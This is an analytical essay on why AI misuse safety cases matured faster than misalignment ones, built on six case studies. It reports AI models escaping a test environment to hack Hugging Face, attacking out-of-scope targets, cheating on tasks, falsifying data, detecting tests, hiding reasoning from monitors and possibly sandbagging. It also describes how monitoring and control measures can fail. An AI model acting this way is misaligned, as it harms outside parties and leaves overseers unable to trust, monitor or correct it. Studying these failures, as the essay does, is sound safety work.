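Logs of computing jobs could provide a more informative record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job with the hours it used, the user, the model and the data. Monitoring would have its own category, and one sample entry shows a safeguards account running a misuse classifier. An auditor with access to this log could add up the computing power used for each kind of risk. However, the proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so its public summary is designed to separate capabilities work from other work. The auditor would have to ask for the split between misuse and misalignment.

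Without such records, the claim that misuse received more effort depends mainly on work that leaves few public traces, such as running classifiers, investigating accounts and answering alerts. Companies clearly do a lot of this work, and they may put far more effort into it than into alignment research. But for research published up to early 2025, the evidence is mostly against the claim.

The paper counts also suggest why a fair amount of alignment research did not produce mature arguments about misalignment. Of the 28 alignment papers left after excluding those on human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, only one was about model organisms, and none was about controlling a model that might be misaligned. Anthropic's later risk reports relied on work on both model organisms and control. The companies had put much more effort into understanding models and making them more helpful than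 into the kinds of evidence that a safety case would need.

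## Cases in which the two explanations predict different results

Counts of papers and staff are too rough to distinguish the difficulty explanation from the incentives explanation. Specific episodes are sometimes more informative, if the two explanations predict different results. None of the six episodes below is an experiment, and other factors could have produced much the same outcome in each.

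### More than two years on misalignment at Anthropic

If difficulty caused the gap, a company that works on misalignment arguments for years should still end up with a weaker argument than it has for misuse, and more staff wouldn't have helped much. If incentives caused the gap, progress should be slow until somebody needs the result and fast after that.

Anthropic comes close to this situation. Bowman said in November 2025 that the company had been working on misalignment safety cases for more than two years. The pilot sabotage report took about six months, even though several projects on the subject were already under way when work on it began.

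The misuse argument also took a long time to develop. Anthropic published its policy linking safeguards to capabilities in September 2023 and first relied on biological safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. Bowman's remark implies that the misalignment work started no later than about the autumn of 2023, roughly two years before the pilot report appeared. These starting dates are imprecise, because a company may begin work on classifiers well before or after it publishes a policy about them, but by these dates the two efforts differ in length by only a few months. Their results differ more, since the misuse work supported a release, while no release depended on the misalignment work's verdict of "very low".

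How the team used its time fits the incentive explanation fairly well. Its earlier exercises included detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models, and a company that needed an answer about a current product would not start there. Some of the six months also went to things that only have to be learned once, such as which files METR could see and what it should ask for, which Anthropic and METR needed several attempts to settle. Bowman expected later reports to be faster, and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed the pilot in less than four months.

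Practice made the reports quicker to write, but it didn't produce a numerical estimate of risk. Of the evidence, the lack of an estimate best fits the difficulty explanation.

Such a report may also not have been needed until later. In 2023 no Claude model could have carried out much sabotage, so hypothetical future models may have been the only sensible subject. Bowman also gave no headcount, so "two years" doesn't show how much effort was involved.

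### Authors with nothing to sell

UK AISI and Redwood Research don't sell AI models. If commercial pressure caused misuse arguments to mature first, these organizations' arguments about misuse and misalignment should be roughly equally mature. If difficulty caused it, their misuse arguments should still be more mature than their misalignment arguments.

In January 2025, researchers from UK AISI and Redwood, including Clymer, sketched a safety case for containing a misaligned model. They had no product to sell, and they worked out this argument four months before Clymer and colleagues published their example misuse safety case. The sketch argued that an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company could not leak sensitive information even if it tried. A red team would deliberately build models that attempt the leak, and the developer would use the results to estimate cautiously how likely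 a leak was in real use. The misuse case uses much the same method, but the opponent is a human user instead of the model.

They had less success arguing that a model wouldn't try. Researchers at UK AISI also sketched an argument that training a model through debate would keep it honest, but this argument depended on solving research problems that were still open.

UK AISI has encountered a similar obstacle in its practical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which UK AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise and apparent internet access. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

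Those figures are as precise as any from a jailbreak test, but UK AISI couldn't determine what they meant for real use. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, 12% greatly overstates the risk. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so UK AISI couldn't rely on such reasoning. Customers and product managers played no part in this problem, so it is good evidence for the difficulty explanation.

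The comparison isn't entirely free of commercial influence, though. Clymer and colleagues started from a "patchwork of evidence" that existed because companies had already paid people to attack their safeguards. A government institute also depends on companies for access, and a company about to release a model may be more willing to have its classifiers tested than the model's motives. Commercial influence could therefore have helped safety arguments about misuse mature first, even among authors with no commercial interest of their own.

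### Cheating that customers can see

Reward hacking is a misalignment problem that customers want fixed, because they don't want to pay for code that only appears to work. If demand were enough to solve the problem, developers should have nearly eliminated it by now, but if difficulty matters more, it should persist despite the demand.

AI models still cheat, but at very different rates. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and the seven models that cheated least all came from these two companies. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

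A rate of 62.8% can't be the best that current methods allow if another company has reached 0.8%, so developers' choices and skills evidently matter a lot. But customers' dislike of cheating doesn't explain the differences between companies' rates, since all these companies sell to people who dislike it.

Part of the difficulty is specifying what counts as cheating. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident points out that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to say during training which shortcuts to punish. Large-scale training also includes some tasks that are broken by accident and can't be solved honestly, and it rewards a model that finds another way to pass them.

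Even the best rate may not be low enough. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent cheats with probability $c$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance that it cheats at least once is

$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

If there were 50 opportunities to cheat each day (an invented figure), a rate of 0.8% would give a 33% chance of cheating at least once a day, and a rate of 4.1% would give an 88% chance. Real opportunities may be less tempting than Gray Swan's scenarios, in which case both daily chances are too high.

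IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a second test with rather different results, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In October 2026, its index listed Opus 5.5 with a cheating rate of 11%, the lowest of any model. Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75%. Opus 5.5 was therefore nearly three times as likely to cheat on one test as on the other. Such rates are useful for comparing models, but they depend too much on the choice of scenarios to be used directly in a safety case.

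OpenAI's position seems to have changed quickly. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz cited UK AISI tests from July in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. OpenAI's models consistently did worse than Anthropic's. By December, an OpenAI model topped Gray Swan's list. The size of the improvement is unknown because the tests were different, but OpenAI gained a strong new reason to work on the problem between the two tests.

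Two independent organisations publish rankings of models by reward hacking, but no one could produce such a ranking for goals that models conceal, as one would expect if ease of measurement matters. Customers also care more about reward hacking than about concealed goals, so we can't tell from this case whether ease of measurement or customer demand had more effect.

### Four companies with similar products

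In August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all selling general-purpose chatbots, and all said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. The problem was about equally hard for each of them, and they had broadly the same kinds of customers and were subject to broadly the same laws. Both explanations, in their simplest forms, predict that the four companies' misuse arguments would be about equally good.

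The evidence that AI companies published about their misuse safeguards varied in quality. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence, but found that Google DeepMind's report didn't say that its classifiers blocked harmful answers, or how well. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were. It also said its model answered almost no harmful requests even without them, though the model did answer direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI's protections might have been deliberately narrow but effective.

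The incentive explanation can account for these differences between companies if it includes pressures that vary among them, such as reputation and recruitment. Anthropic had presented itself as the safety-minded company, so it had more to lose from a thin report. Google DeepMind's policy described its protections as recommendations to the whole industry that would reduce risk to society only if every relevant company adopted similar ones. A company that thinks this way has less reason to go first. The difficulty explanation accounts for the differences less easily, although Anthropic and OpenAI may have had better people for this job.

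The companies ranked differently on their plans for misalignment. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's plan was good in the abstract but not credible without more detail, and OpenAI's was ambiguous about when it would take effect. xAI's was "deeply confused", because it relied on measuring how often a model lied in certain situations and then training or prompting it to be more honest, which would miss a model that schemed subtly. A company's general seriousness about safety would not by itself explain why Google DeepMind looked so much better on misalignment than on misuse. The usual lead of misuse over misalignment was hard to see in its published documents, and may have been reversed.

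Published evidence is only an indirect measure of a company's safeguards. Google DeepMind used classifiers, and it may have had good test results that it preferred not to share with attackers or competitors. Anthropic, which published the most, was not running its biological classifiers on some platforms at the time.

Since then, outsiders have had evidence beyond what each company publishes. Gray Swan measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Prompt injection is a different problem from biological misuse, but the result shows that a company can publish little and still build strong defences. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under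 sustained pressure.

OpenAI now gathers its evidence more carefully. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so a good score was less likely to mean that Astra had memorised the attacks. xAI's most striking new figure, the 50.9% cheating rate, is about misalignment. These results don't show whether Google DeepMind or xAI has since written a complete misuse argument, because a good test score is only one part of a safety case.

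### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to score better on a test of hacking skill.

The incident suddenly made a weak argument about misalignment more damaging to OpenAI. If incentives had been holding such arguments back, the arguments should have improved soon afterwards. If difficulty was the main obstacle, there should have been a lot of new work but not much better evidence about what the models would do.

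OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said it had incurred "great cost", but gave no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the incident at $4 million to $15 million.

The continuing cost of monitoring may be larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI later extended monitoring for misalignment to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model had access to tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports an increase in the computing power OpenAI devotes to understanding how its models reason.

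OpenAI made its training requirements stricter. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It began rewarding models for recognising that a task was broken and stopping safely. It also said it would set severity thresholds for when misbehaviour should lead to immediate containment, a correction during training, or a correction before the next run.

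Oversight changed too. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff had more latitude before. In June, after responders traced suspicious traffic to agents using a software service as a message board, the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI promised clearer rules about who must respond to such a discovery and who may stop a run.

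OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had protections against misalignment in its products, including instructions to the model and a second model that reviewed risky actions, but hadn't applied them to the internal tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software from ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. This supports the incentive explanation particularly well, because OpenAI knew how to reduce the risk considerably and had done so in the products its customers used.

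OpenAI had a reason to leave some protections off, because a test of maximum hacking ability has to let the model hack. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, which can raise an alarm without making the model less capable. OpenAI also had monitoring tools, since by its own account it was already monitoring many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and most of the work of its internal coding agents.

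The arguments themselves improved in some ways. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it disclosed the incident, with an unusually detailed comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
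| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, without the usual confirmation rules | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

The first two rows are for the highest level of reasoning effort.

OpenAI cited these tests as a reason to go ahead with the release, so its evidence about alignment now affected a real decision. But the tests compared the new model with an earlier one that had helped break into another company. The new model could do better than that and still not be safe enough, and OpenAI did not set an acceptable number of flags.

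There is also a problem with the last row. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor read the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra revealed less in its reasoning than Sol did. Let $m_S$ and $m_A$ be the shares of serious misbehaviour that the monitor catches in Sol and Astra. The true rate for Astra, relative to Sol, is then

$$\frac{34/m_A}{73/m_S} \approx 0.47 \times \frac{m_S}{m_A}.$$

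If the monitor was only 47% as good at catching Astra's misbehavior as the other model's, the two models misbehaved equally often. A drop that large is unlikely, since OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often obvious without the reasoning, but a smaller drop could explain part of the result.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. It saw the model falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, about half of Apollo's samples from Astra included a stated suspicion that it was in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch Astra covertly underperforming in tests. OpenAI said it would not let monitoring deteriorate past a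 certain limit without new ways to show alignment, but didn't specify the limit.

Within two months OpenAI had better containment, more monitoring and lower measured rates of misbehaviour, but one of its main sources of evidence about a model's intentions had become less reliable. More effort could not quickly make up for that. Mowshowitz was harsher in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), arguing that the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

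The incident isn't a clean test of incentives, because OpenAI's models had also become more capable. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, at which its policy required stronger protections. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but a week later it described them as a response to both the incident and Astra's abilities. The incident also can't explain everything in the table. OpenAI had been developing many of its alignment methods well before July, and some of Astra's improvements came from its pretraining data, and pretraining must have happened earlier.

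The incident also mostly raised the value of preventing misbehaviour that people can see. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, who thought the models had found an unexpected way to pursue the goal OpenAI set them and had shown no sign of scheming. A company could respond fully to such an incident and still have little new to say about hidden goals.

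### Models that anyone can download

Companies that release a model's weights usually earn nothing from each later use and can't cut off users who misuse the model. Both explanations predict that these companies' misuse arguments will be immature, the incentive explanation because nobody pays for them and the difficulty explanation because the usual safeguards don't work on a model the developer no longer controls. If such a developer tried hard to improve its argument, the incentive explanation predicts that the argument would mature, while the difficulty explanation predicts that it would remain immature.

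Clymer and colleagues' method suggests that trying hard wouldn't be enough. In their uplift model, safeguards reduce risk because an attacker loses time evading them, and the loss grows with the number of requests. Someone with the weights only has to remove the model's refusals once. If that takes a time $F$, the earlier equation becomes

$$p_{\text{post}}(r/Q + F) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

In the earlier example with invented figures, a novice had an even chance of success on day 30 without safeguards and on day 90 with them. If removing the refusals takes two days, the novice reaches an even chance on day 32. Once somebody posts the altered model online, everyone else reaches it on day 30. The promise to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month is also useless.

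A developer of downloadable models therefore has to make a different argument. It can show that the model is too weak to help with misuse, that the model never learned the dangerous material, or that equally good models are already available. The last argument is easy to make honestly for a model that is behind the competition, but not for the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Each release also makes the next one easier to defend, because it adds to the models already available.

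UK AISI has scientific doubts about leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and it has no model to sell. That fits the difficulty explanation, although few organisations have put much effort into the method, and more work might resolve the doubts.

Theft of model weights is a better test, because companies that sell access to their models have strong commercial reasons to protect their most valuable asset and can draw on decades of security expertise. If demand and inherited know-how were enough, these companies should have had excellent arguments that nobody could steal their models, but in August 2025 they didn't. Stein-Perlman used a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and thought current models needed at least the third level, mainly to keep criminals out. He found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached the second level credible but considered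 that level inadequate, and he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above it. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised criminals, but shortly before its standard came into force, it had narrowed the standard to exclude insiders who could get access to the systems that handle the weights.

Misuse arguments were weak here despite strong incentives. The main reason may be that companies know roughly what to build but are unwilling to accept the delay. Stein-Perlman thought that even a safety-focused company shouldn't be alone in adopting the highest level of security, partly because less careful competitors would overtake it.

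Buyers of downloadable models have reason to care about alignment. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a business hosting such a model itself would want to know that it had reasonable alignment built in. If demand determined how well models are aligned, these models should do relatively well on tests of their default behavior. Yet iAfrica reports that they were among the worst for cheating, and that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 prompt injections. Their developers may have smaller safety teams, or their customers may care more about price. Either would be a reason for poor alignment unrelated to how hard the problem is.

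### The six cases side by side

| Case | If difficulty caused the gap | If incentives caused it | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's long effort | A weak argument despite years of work | Slow progress until someone needs the result | More than two years to a first report, then a faster second one, neither with a numerical estimate | Earlier models were too weak to need such a report |
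| UK AISI and Redwood | Better arguments on misuse even without a product | Equally good arguments on both | Similar methods for misuse and containment, but not for showing that a model wouldn't try | Companies had already paid for misuse testing |
| Reward hacking | Cheating persists despite demand | Demand nearly eliminates it | It persists, at rates from 0.8% to 62.8% | Developers' choices and skills |
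| Four companies in 2025 | Similar misuse arguments | Similar misuse arguments, unless reputations differ | Much more evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI | Some companies publish less than they know |
| Hugging Face incident | More activity, little better proof | Better arguments soon afterwards | Better containment and lower measured rates, but less readable reasoning | Astra's hacking ability required new protections anyway |
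| Downloadable models | Weak misuse arguments even where someone tries | Weak arguments until someone pays | Weak arguments, and also weak ones about theft, which companies want to prevent | The cost of strong security, and smaller safety teams |
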